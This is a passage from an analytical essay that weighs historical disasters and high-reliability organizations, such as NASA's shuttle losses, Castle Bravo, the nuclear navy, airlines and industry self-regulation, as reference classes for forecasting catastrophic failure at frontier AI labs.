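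Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. A later NASA study, which Pearlman (2011) cites from the newspaper Florida Today, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. If these figures are right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before it without a loss. Officials took those flights as evidence of safety, but by the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are consistent with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight.

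### Normalization of deviance

As Jones recounts, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had followed the safety rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, although she had first suspected them of knowingly breaking the rules to launch on time. For example, the managers had issued a formal waiver, based on a risk assessment, for a launch restriction that the commission thought they had simply ignored.

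Vaughan's explanation was the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to see warning signs as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each time a shuttle returned safely with a damaged seal, the next damaged seal seemed less alarming. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* applies the term to both shuttle accidents.

In 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come loose and damaged its left wing. Shuttles had been losing foam for years, although the design requirements didn't allow it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that managers had come to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem rather than a danger to the flight.

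Feynman had found similar reasoning about cracked turbine blades in the shuttle's engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counted any crack as a failure. NASA staff argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. They reasoned that they could inspect the blades between flights and replace any that had cracked.

Vaughan writes that over the years before both accidents, "technical experts defined risk away". This suggests another way talent could be dangerous, since capable people can find convincing reasons to carry on. But less capable people might have missed the damage, or accepted it without argument.

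Jones puts more weight on the design. Apollo crews sat above their rockets in a capsule with a tough heat shield, and could escape during launch. Shuttle crews sat beside the rockets, with fragile tiles as their heat shield and no escape system. If Jones is right, better habits would have reduced the risk, but the shuttle would still have been dangerous.

Writing about AI now often cites the Challenger disaster. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) present it as a failure to combine what different people in an organization knew about a danger, and they see similar weaknesses in AI development. Their argument doesn't depend on how talented the staff are. They also say that the risks behind such disasters were well known beforehand. That may be true, but to use it in a forecast we would need to know how often organizations ignore known risks without a disaster, as NASA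 did for years before Challenger.

People also cite Challenger to argue that the AI industry won't take safety seriously until it has a comparable disaster. The shuttle's history partly supports this. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) estimates that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after the accidents, and was almost ten times lower by the end of the program. But CAIB concluded, according to Jones, that the organizational problems behind Challenger were still there in 2003. An organization can fix the part that broke without changing the habits that led to the accident. And the AI industry couldn't learn from a first disaster that caused human extinction.

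### Castle Bravo and the wrong explanation

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, though scientists had predicted 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The usual explanation is that the designers assumed lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would add almost nothing to the yield. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to the lithium fuel's unexpected contribution. The story is memorable because some of the best physicists in the world seem to have made one simple mistake.

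It is also wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 contributed only a little to the yield, according to modern calculations at Los Alamos. At their request, colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, did an independent check and got a similar result.

The physicists really did know little about lithium-7. Between March and July 1954, the accepted figure for how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. This made the lithium-7 explanation plausible enough to appear in the laboratory's internal documents. Bates and Chadwick suspect another flaw in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they think the cause may never be fully understood.

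The yield also wasn't the main reason people were harmed. Radioactive fallout overexposed about 665 people on nearby atolls, according to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). The bomb's designers had calculated before the test that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached the atolls even at the expected yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. The scientists had prepared for a larger explosion than they expected. Their serious mistake was in the fallout forecast, which did not adequately consider material falling from the stratosphere.

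Castle Bravo still supports the weak claim, since very able scientists made at least two serious errors. But anyone who uses it to explain how experts fail has to identify the cause correctly, and an incorrect explanation circulated for decades.

### The list of inventors

Yudkowsky and Soares's list in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* consists of individuals rather than organizations. Besides the rocket pioneer Max Valier, it includes Isaac Newton, who poisoned himself with mercury during years of alchemy, and Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. It also includes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who smoked and whose work people used to dispute the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cure for cancer and heart disease.

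Some of these examples are weaker than others. Fisher died of colon cancer, which is 39 percent more common among long-term smokers, according to the supplement. If smoking accounts for the whole difference, about 39 of every 139 long-term smokers with the disease got it from smoking, so the chance that smoking killed Fisher is about 28 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know whether it did. Pauling's example shows that a brilliant person can be stubbornly wrong, but it doesn't show that his work killed him.

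Even if we accept every example, the list supports only the weak claim. To support the strong claim, we would need to know how many inventors survived similar risks and how less gifted people fared with the same materials.

The list is still a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI must be safe because intelligent people are building it. But according to the supplement, the cases differ in an important way, because Fisher, Newton and Midgley convinced themselves that something dangerous was safe, while many leaders of AI companies openly say their technology could be catastrophic.

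NASA's managers also differed from these leaders in saying the risk was 1 in 100,000, whereas Amodei's estimate for AI is at least 10 percent. Even if Amodei is making a mistake, he acknowledges that there is a serious risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think people in the field have become used to risks that no bridge engineer would accept. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

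### Apollo as a counterexample

The Apollo program landed six crews on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 and brought all of them home. According to Jones, a NASA risk analysis had put the chance of success below 5 percent. If that was the chance for each mission, the probability of at least six successful landings in seven attempts would have been about one in ten million. Either the analysis was much too pessimistic or the engineers removed most of the risk.

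Jones credits the engineers' fear of failure. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Afterward, NASA redesigned the spacecraft with less flammable materials, and working engineers could challenge a design at any time.

NASA's administrator had meanwhile stopped the risk analysis because he felt "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Apollo's success then seemed to confirm that careful design made such numbers unnecessary. If Jones is right that this overconfidence allowed NASA to build a much more dangerous vehicle, then success can make a talented organization less careful.

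NASA ran both Apollo and the shuttle and had plenty of talented people both times, so talent alone can't explain why Apollo lost no crews in flight and the shuttle lost two. Jones mentions other differences, including Apollo's much larger budget and stronger support in Congress.

However, Apollo may not have been much safer. It made only eleven crewed flights, and at the shuttle's overall loss rate of 2 in 135, it would have had about an 85 percent chance of losing no crew in space. Even at a loss rate of 1 in 9, the chance would have been 27 percent. Apollo 13 nearly lost its crew when an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon.

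### What a test of the strong claim would need

None of these cases provides a base rate to support the strong claim. The investigators set out to explain particular accidents. They didn't measure how often organizations with exceptional staff fail, or compare those organizations with others attempting the same work.

A simple comparison of the two groups could also mislead, because talented organizations probably attempt harder projects. In this invented example, each group carries out 1,000 projects.

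| | Hard projects that failed | Easy projects that failed | All projects that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented organizations | 160 of 800 (20%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) |
| Other organizations | 60 of 200 (30%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |

The talented organizations fail more than twice as often overall, but less often on each kind of project. Someone who knew only the totals might conclude that talent makes failure more likely. We already know that a frontier lab's work is hard, so the first column is the relevant one.

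A good study would measure talent before anyone knew how the projects turned out, to avoid the hindsight problem that Denrell described. It would also separate talent from fame and ambition, which often go with it. The LTCM case suggests that fame weakens outside scrutiny. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that optimistic people are more likely to start a bold company, which would make founders overconfident whether or not they were talented.

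Talent could also reduce mistakes while making outsiders less likely to catch them. Suppose an ordinary firm makes ten dangerous mistakes and outsiders catch eight, leaving two. A firm with famous staff makes only five, but outsiders trust it more and catch just two, leaving three. If it had made only three mistakes and outsiders had still caught two, one would have remained, and it would have been safer than the ordinary firm. We don't know which example is closer to the truth for AI, and until we do, learning that a lab employs brilliant people should change our estimate of its risk very little.

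### Whether talent helps depends on feedback

A common reply to both claims is that talent helps people when they quickly find out that they are wrong, and misleads them when they don't. NASA offers some evidence for this. Feynman criticized how it handled the shuttle's boosters and engines but thought its method of checking the flight software was excellent. Programmers tested each new piece of code and then larger and larger sections. A separate group then tried to find faults in the finished program, as if it were a customer. This group had found errors only about six times, and NASA treated each one as very serious and studied how it had arisen.

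The engineers also learned from failures of the main engines, although the engines' design process was less careful. The engines had about sixteen serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, thirteen of them in the first half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting problems the engineers already knew about. Feedback from the O-rings was harder to interpret, because some were damaged in flight but the shuttle always returned safely until Challenger.

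But fast feedback isn't enough. LTCM could see every day what its investments were worth. For most of the fund's life, these values suggested that the partners' methods worked, because nothing like August 1998 had happened yet.

Anesthesia is another difficult case for this reply. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement quotes Hyman and Silver's finding that between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 uses of anesthesia ended in death in the 1950s. The rate then stayed about the same for more than two decades. In the 1980s anesthesiologists adopted simple monitoring standards, which the supplement credits with reducing deaths a hundredfold.

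Anesthesiologists usually found out quickly when a patient had died, but each of them saw few deaths. With 500 patients a year and a death rate of 1 in 10,000, an anesthesiologist would see one death about every twenty years and could easily attribute it to bad luck. Researchers had studied anesthesia deaths extensively, though, so the profession as a whole had the information. Hyman and Silver think the profession had grown used to a death rate that was good by the standards of medicine at the time.

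A frontier lab gets quick feedback on whether its model can write working code. It may get none on how the model would behave in a rare situation where a mistake could be catastrophic. The lab's success at improving the model's coding is therefore weak evidence about whether it can prevent such mistakes. In choosing comparisons, whether an organization could discover its mistakes before they did serious harm probably matters more than how clever its staff were.

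## The argument from organizations that manage great hazards safely

People who are optimistic about frontier labs often cite airlines and the US nuclear navy, which have worked with dangerous technology for decades and had few disasters. They argue from this record that disaster can't be the normal result of such work, and that labs could avoid it too if they adopted the same methods.

Before expecting a similar record from a lab, we would have to know why these organizations have been safe and whether the same causes would operate at the lab.

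### The records and their exposure

The US Navy's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports that by December 2024 its reactors had run for more than 7,600 reactor-years without a reactor accident. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight of those accidents were fatal and killed 394 people on board, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026).

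Civil nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Their three best-known accidents wrecked five reactors: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

| | Exposure | Serious accidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US naval reactors | 7,600 reactor-years | 0 | Below 1 in 2,500 reactor-years (95 percent bound) |
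| Civil nuclear power | About 20,000 reactor-years | 5 wrecked reactors | 1 in 4,000 reactor-years |
| Airlines, 2025 | 38.7 million flights | 8 fatal accidents | 1 in 4.8 million flights |

The naval figure is an upper bound from the rule of three. If naval reactors were as risky as civil ones, at 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, the Navy would have expected about two accidents by now, with a 15 percent chance of none. The record alone therefore doesn't prove that the Navy runs its reactors more safely than power companies do. Its 97 reactors would have to run for another three thousand years without an accident to show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

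The Navy also measures its record by distance traveled, now more than 179 million miles according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). But a reactor can have an accident in port, as several Soviet ones did, so reactor-years measure exposure better.

All these rates depend on what counts as an accident. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 85 airline accidents in 2025 (*Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*), two-thirds more than IATA counted over about the same number of flights. Counting Fukushima once, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, would lower the nuclear accident rate to about 1 in 6,700. Including smaller accidents would raise it.

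The Navy has also lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with a total of 228 people on board. Naval Sea Systems Command's *USS Thresher* (2023) attributes the loss of Thresher to uncontrolled flooding and says the cause of Scorpion's loss is unknown. The Navy doesn't count either as a reactor accident. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, explain that the reactor fuel should stay intact on the sea floor. Anyone who hopes a lab will be as safe as the nuclear navy should therefore specify whether they mean the safety of its reactors or of its submarines as a whole.

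### What the Berkeley group found

In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did hazardous work every day but had few accidents. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* describes how La Porte arranged for the group to do fieldwork on two aircraft carriers. The group also studied air traffic control, nuclear power stations and electricity networks.

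On an aircraft carrier, jets take off and land a short distance apart on a crowded, slippery deck. The group found that even the most junior sailor could suspend launches. Officers never punished sailors for suspensions that proved unnecessary, and often praised those who were right to suspend. Crews also checked each other's work. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, reports that at least three people shared control over setting the arresting gear, which stops a plane as it lands.

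When an air traffic controller was busy, colleagues would also come over to watch for problems. Across carriers, air traffic control and power operations, the researchers found expert staff, stable technical processes and leaders who gave safety a high priority. In the group's words, people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", yet they worried about becoming complacent.

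The organizational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized the thinking of such organizations in five principles, which Flight Safety Australia illustrates mostly with examples from aviation.

- *Preoccupation with failure.* Staff treat small faults as warnings. When engineers found unsuitable circuit breakers in some Saab airliners, they didn't just replace them. They worked out that the wires could overheat and cause a fire, and a bulletin warned other operators.
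- *Reluctance to simplify.* Investigators don't settle for a label such as "pilot error", because it hides what the failure might reveal about the organization.
- *Sensitivity to operations.* Managers find out how the work is really going. One hospital administrator called managers to a meeting of several hours, ended it early, and told them to spend the rest of the time talking to staff on the wards.
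- *Commitment to resilience.* People prepare for surprises, as when a pilot who navigates with a tablet also carries a paper map.
- *Deference to expertise.* In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

Researchers disagree about which organizations count as highly reliable. Roberts proposed using the term for an organization that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that many hazardous activities could go wrong at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organization with one disaster a day could pass the test. They recommend comparing accident rates for a given activity over a common period. They add that carrier landings, a standard example of high reliability, have a higher accident rate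 than many other dangerous activities.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a much gloomier conclusion from the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

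In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. *Interactive complexity* means parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means the parts depend on each other so closely that a problem in one soon spreads. In a system with both, small failures can combine unexpectedly and get out of control before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident, and thought people shouldn't build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

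Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature came loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

An accident can be unavoidable in the long run and still be very unlikely in any one place. If a plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident each year, its staff could easily work there for a whole career without seeing one. With a hundred such plants, the chance of at least one accident in fifty years is about 63 percent. A small risk at each AI lab can likewise add up to a large one for the industry.

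Perrow could therefore be right about the industry while the Berkeley group is right about each plant. To forecast whether frontier labs will fail, we need a failure rate, which Perrow's theory doesn't provide.

Perrow's theory should at least predict which industries have more accidents, but Leveson and colleagues think it does this badly. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He put manufacturing in the group that should be safest, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Part of the problem is that his scheme ignores what can go wrong. A bakery and a chemical plant both transform materials, but only the chemical plant could release a cloud of poison.

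Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex some systems were by how often they had accidents. If so, his theory is partly circular. To avoid the same problem, anyone who applies it to AI has to measure how complex and tightly coupled the labs' systems are without looking at their accident records.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near-misses in what should have been a favorable case for the Berkeley group, since the military had handled thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or war.

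During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook what was apparently a bear climbing the fence for a human intruder, shot at it, and sounded the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the one for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer had to drive toward the planes and signal the pilots to stop.

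In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Bombers on this route watched the early-warning radar station there in case a Soviet attack cut off communication with it. Here too, a safety measure had created a new danger, because if the plane had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

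Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He found that the military had often failed to learn from its mistakes, partly because people had reasons to hide them or play them down.

Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near-misses could show either that the military was lucky or that its defenses worked well. Suppose there were twenty near-misses. If each had a 10 percent chance of becoming a disaster, the probability of escaping all twenty would be 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would be about 82 percent. The lack of a disaster therefore favors the second explanation by a factor of nearly seven. But even at 1 percent each, the chance of at least one disaster would be 18 percent, which is high for a nuclear war. That chance would rise with each additional near-miss historians discovered.

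La Porte answered Sagan in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994). He wrote that the Berkeley researchers had never claimed that an organization could prevent every accident, or that the features they observed were enough to guarantee safety. They had described how some unusually successful organizations worked, and he considered this compatible with much of what Perrow had found. This is a fair defense of the research, but it weakens the optimistic argument about AI. If the researchers don't claim that these features were enough to keep an aircraft carrier safe, we can't cite their work as proof that the same features would be enough for a lab.

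### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues argue that both sides confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning the people who live nearby, and a plant that is never built is safe but produces nothing.

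A system can also fail when every component works. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during its descent, which produced a brief false signal of the kind engineers expected. Its software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the lander crashed. Each part had met its requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the parts would interact. Making each part more reliable or adding a second copy of the software wouldn't have helped.

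The critics also doubt that giving more authority to junior staff always improves safety. A sailor with authority over carrier landings can only stop them, and stopping one is almost always safe because there is little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off from another runway. The pilots couldn't see the whole situation, so the solution was to change the procedures or the runways.

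Their most damaging objection is that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are loosely coupled, so Perrow would have predicted their safety. The Berkeley group's supporters cite both as complex, tightly coupled systems that rarely fail. But controllers keep planes far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so there is usually time to correct a mistake before it spreads. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes.

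A defender of the Berkeley group could reply that somebody chose the distance between planes, and controllers have to keep enforcing it when airlines want more flights. This seems right, and it changes the advice. An organization that wants to copy air traffic control should first try to build the same kind of slack into its technology, and then work on its culture.

Leveson and colleagues recommend treating safety as a problem of control. Engineers first decide which conditions must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and then check whether everyone from the operator to the regulator has the information and authority to enforce them. In their model of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, pushing for faster development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because engineers had to redo so much work. An early emphasis on safety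 improved both the schedule and the budget. These results come from a simulation, but they are evidence against the assumption that safety always slows development.

### The safe navy and the unsafe one

The Berkeley group chose organizations with good safety records, so, as Leveson and colleagues point out, its cases can't show that the practices the researchers saw caused those records. NASA also had expert staff and backup systems, including a second seal behind the one that failed on Challenger. A better test is to compare safe organizations with unsafe ones that did the same job.

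The Soviet navy is the obvious comparison because it also put pressurized-water reactors in submarines during the Cold War. It damaged five reactors beyond repair, and more than twenty people died from radiation, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*. If the two navies had had equal exposure and equal risk, each accident would have been equally likely to happen in either, and the probability that all five would be Soviet would be 1 in 32. The difference is therefore probably real, though a shared design flaw could make the accidents less independent than this calculation assumes.

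The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, reports that people attribute the American record to standardized reactors and maintenance and to good training. It adds that safety had become a priority for the Soviets by the late 1970s.

A comparison of all submarine losses would include some with other causes. For example, the list of deadly Soviet accidents in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help* (2005) starts with S-117, a diesel submarine that sank in 1952.

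This comparison is good evidence for part of the optimistic argument. Two organizations used similar technology for the same purpose and got very different results, so the technology alone doesn't determine the failure rate. But the comparison also shows how much the optimist gains by choosing the American navy as the reference class. If we assume that the Soviet navy had as many reactor-years as the American one, the two together wrecked a reactor about once every 3,000 reactor-years. A reference class of all the American armed forces would also include SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho that exploded in 1961 and killed three people.

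### The first years and the later ones

The choice of period matters as much as the choice of organization. The US Navy destroyed 776 of its aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. These counts cover all naval aircraft, not only those on carriers, and don't account for how much the Navy flew. If it flew a third as many hours in 2015 as in 1954, the loss rate fell by a factor of about 37 instead of 111. The improvement is large in either case, but the Berkeley group began studying the carriers three decades after 1954 and missed the years when the Navy was still learning.

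Submarines became safer too. Naval Sea Systems Command counts sixteen American submarines lost outside combat between the start of World War I and 1963, about one every three years. After losing Thresher, the Navy created a program called SUBSAFE, which certifies everything that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it recover from flooding. Its records can trace a piece of metal back to the quarry it came from. The Navy has lost only one submarine since, Scorpion, which wasn't certified.

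SUBSAFE probably helped, but submarine designs also changed over this period, and some of the sixteen losses happened in wartime, when the fleet was much larger. Cox warns in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (2018) that any such list misleads unless we compare it with the thousands of patrols that ended safely. He adds that the total depends on whether we include submarines lost in shipyards or raised and returned to service.

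Air travel has become safer in a similar way. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

A forecast can change greatly depending on which years of an industry's history it is based on. Suppose an industry's yearly chance of a serious accident is 20 percent in the first decade and halves each decade, reaching 1.25 percent in the fifth. Someone who studies only the fifth decade will predict a 12 percent chance of a serious accident over ten years. Someone who averages all five decades will predict 55 percent, and someone who studies only the first will predict 89 percent.

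Frontier labs are young, so the early years of other industries seem the fairer starting point. The mature institutions show what a lab might eventually achieve, but most of them became safe by having accidents and learning from them, which a lab can't do if it can't recover from its first serious accident.

But age is only a rough guide. The Navy's reactors had no accident even in their first years, and the worst accident in civil nuclear power came about three decades after the first power stations. New industries can also borrow methods that older ones learned from their own mistakes. It may matter more whether the technology stays the same long enough for people to master it. Leveson and colleagues found only a few major changes in about 75 years of carrier aviation, and hardly any in three decades of air traffic control. An industry that replaces its technology every year may stay in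 its early period for a long time.

### What the safe organizations had

The organizations with the best records knew their hazards well. Reactor engineers know that a core can overheat, and controllers know that planes can collide. Dulac and colleagues think that lowering risk is fairly easy with such complete knowledge, and that the hard cases are those like the space shuttle. NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers that let the shuttle fly before engineers had fully resolved potential problems with its critical parts.

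They also had many small failures to learn from. Of the 51 airline accidents in 2025, 43 killed nobody on board, and minor faults like the wrong circuit breakers are far more common. The Navy gets similar information by taking apart used reactor cores. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), by the director of the Navy's reactor program, explains that engineers compare how each core performed with what its designers predicted. They can then correct a wrong prediction before it causes an accident.

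Airlines and nuclear power companies also answer to regulators who can ground a plane or close a plant. The nuclear navy is a partial exception. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the reactor program sets and enforces its own safety standards. It also trains every operator, and Houston personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates. The program is limited evidence that other organizations can regulate themselves, because it doesn't have to win customers or beat a competitor to market, and its crews live beside the reactors and depend on them for air and water.

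Finally, these organizations had the money and time to be careful. The reactor program asked Congress for $2.39 billion for 2027, 12 percent more than the year before. That is about $25 million for each of its 96 reactors, although much of it pays for research and new buildings. In peacetime, a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Before the Columbia accident, by contrast, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the International Space Station.

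SUBSAFE had most of these advantages and also a narrow goal. Leveson and colleagues call its results astounding, but point out that keeping water out of a submarine almost never conflicts with the submarine's mission. They doubt that a company could copy the program without major changes. The successful organizations tended to have several of these advantages at once, so we can't infer from their records how well an organization would do with only one or two.

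### When an industry polices itself

Companies without a strict regulator sometimes agree to supervise each other. American nuclear power companies did this in 1979, after Three Mile Island, by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit and grade every plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that each company had a reason to care how the others behaved, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

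American plants did improve. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every nuclear power company joined, leaving no comparison group, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after 1979.

INPO's influence also seems to depend on the regulator. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The owner made major changes only after the commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. And INPO does not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

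The chemical industry started its own scheme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members promised to follow a code of good practice, but in the early years nobody outside the companies checked whether they did, and the American trade association didn't expel members that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members reduced their pollution no faster, and possibly more slowly.

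In later research, published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that membership didn't reduce pollution and seemed to increase it. But in a separate study, they found that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion costs the company money and attracts reporters, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary scheme may work for harms that a company already wants to avoid, but not for harms that fall mostly on other people.

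INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster frightened an industry. INPO had inspectors, penalties and a regulator behind it, while Responsible Care at first had little more than promises. Two cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, but they give some reason to expect more from a voluntary agreement if outsiders can check compliance and violations bring substantial penalties.

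### The bridge engineer's standard

Yudkowsky and Soares use a safe profession, bridge engineering, to make a pessimistic argument. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare the engineers' limit of 1 in 100,000 with Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 percent, which is 10,000 to 25,000 times higher.

The two numbers measure different things. The first is a design target that actual bridges may not meet, just as the space shuttle fell far short of its managers' claims. The second is one person's forecast for a whole technology, including what other companies and malicious users might do with it. Their ratio therefore doesn't show that a lab is 10,000 times more careless than a bridge builder.

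The comparison with bridge building is more persuasive when it is about what risks each profession is willing to accept. A lab's leaders can reply that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the technology anyway, which isn't usually true of a bridge. That might justify continuing, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

Even the bridge standard would be lenient for human extinction. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, far more than anyone would accept from a bridge. A lab also couldn't show from its record that it had met the standard, because that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Bridge engineers don't have to wait for 300,000 bridges to stand for fifty years, because they understand how bridges fail and can calculate the loads and test the steel.

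Someone who expects labs to become as safe as airlines also has to explain why Amodei, who runs a leading lab, puts the danger so high. People who run airlines don't say there is a 10 percent chance that aviation will cause a catastrophe for civilization. Amodei may be too pessimistic, or he may expect the risk to fall as the field matures.

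## Which resemblances matter, and where the labs stand

A resemblance between frontier labs and other organizations should change a forecast only if the shared feature plausibly helps to cause the outcome. Frontier labs publish lofty principles, as Enron did. They hire brilliant people, as NASA did, and some of their leaders worry openly about disaster, as good reactor engineers do. Anyone can extend this list to make failure look more or less likely.

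To test whether a resemblance matters, we can imagine changing that feature and leaving everything else the same. Enron's accounts would have been just as false if it had left its values out of its annual report, but the fraud would probably have come out sooner if its auditor had nothing to lose by speaking up. So the auditor's independence matters to a forecast and the list of values doesn't. The test is only as good as our explanation of what went wrong, and Castle Bravo shows that a mistaken explanation can last for decades. But the test makes people state their explanation, so that others can dispute it.

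Six features pass this test fairly well, though their importance depends on the kind of failure. Outside inspection, for example, works better against fraud than against a hazard nobody understands.

| | Fraud cases | Talent failures | Safe institutions | Frontier labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the hazard | The culprits knew the truth | Partial; experts disagreed or relied on bad models | Very good | Poor for the newest models |
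| Warning from small failures | Plenty, but leaders hid them | Plenty at NASA, which got used to them; few at LTCM | Plenty, and staff study them | Plenty for minor misbehavior; unknown for catastrophe |
| Competitive pressure | Strong pressure to impress investors | Deadlines at NASA, profits at LTCM | Little in the navy, more among airlines | Strong |
| Outside oversight | Captured or deceived | Lenders deferred to LTCM's partners | Strict, though the nuclear navy regulates itself | Growing, but companies control much of the access |
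| Treatment of bad news | Leaders ignored, punished or paid off critics | NASA's managers explained warnings away | Leaders welcome it | Mixed; much disclosure, some of it late or redacted |
| Ability to stop | Stopping would have exposed the fraud | NASA could delay a launch; LTCM couldn't sell in time | Usually good | Good for a single test, doubtful for development as a whole |

None of the three groups matches the labs on every row. The rows also overlap, so two matches may have a single cause. For example, a company under heavy pressure has more reason to dislike bad news.

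### How well the labs understand the hazard

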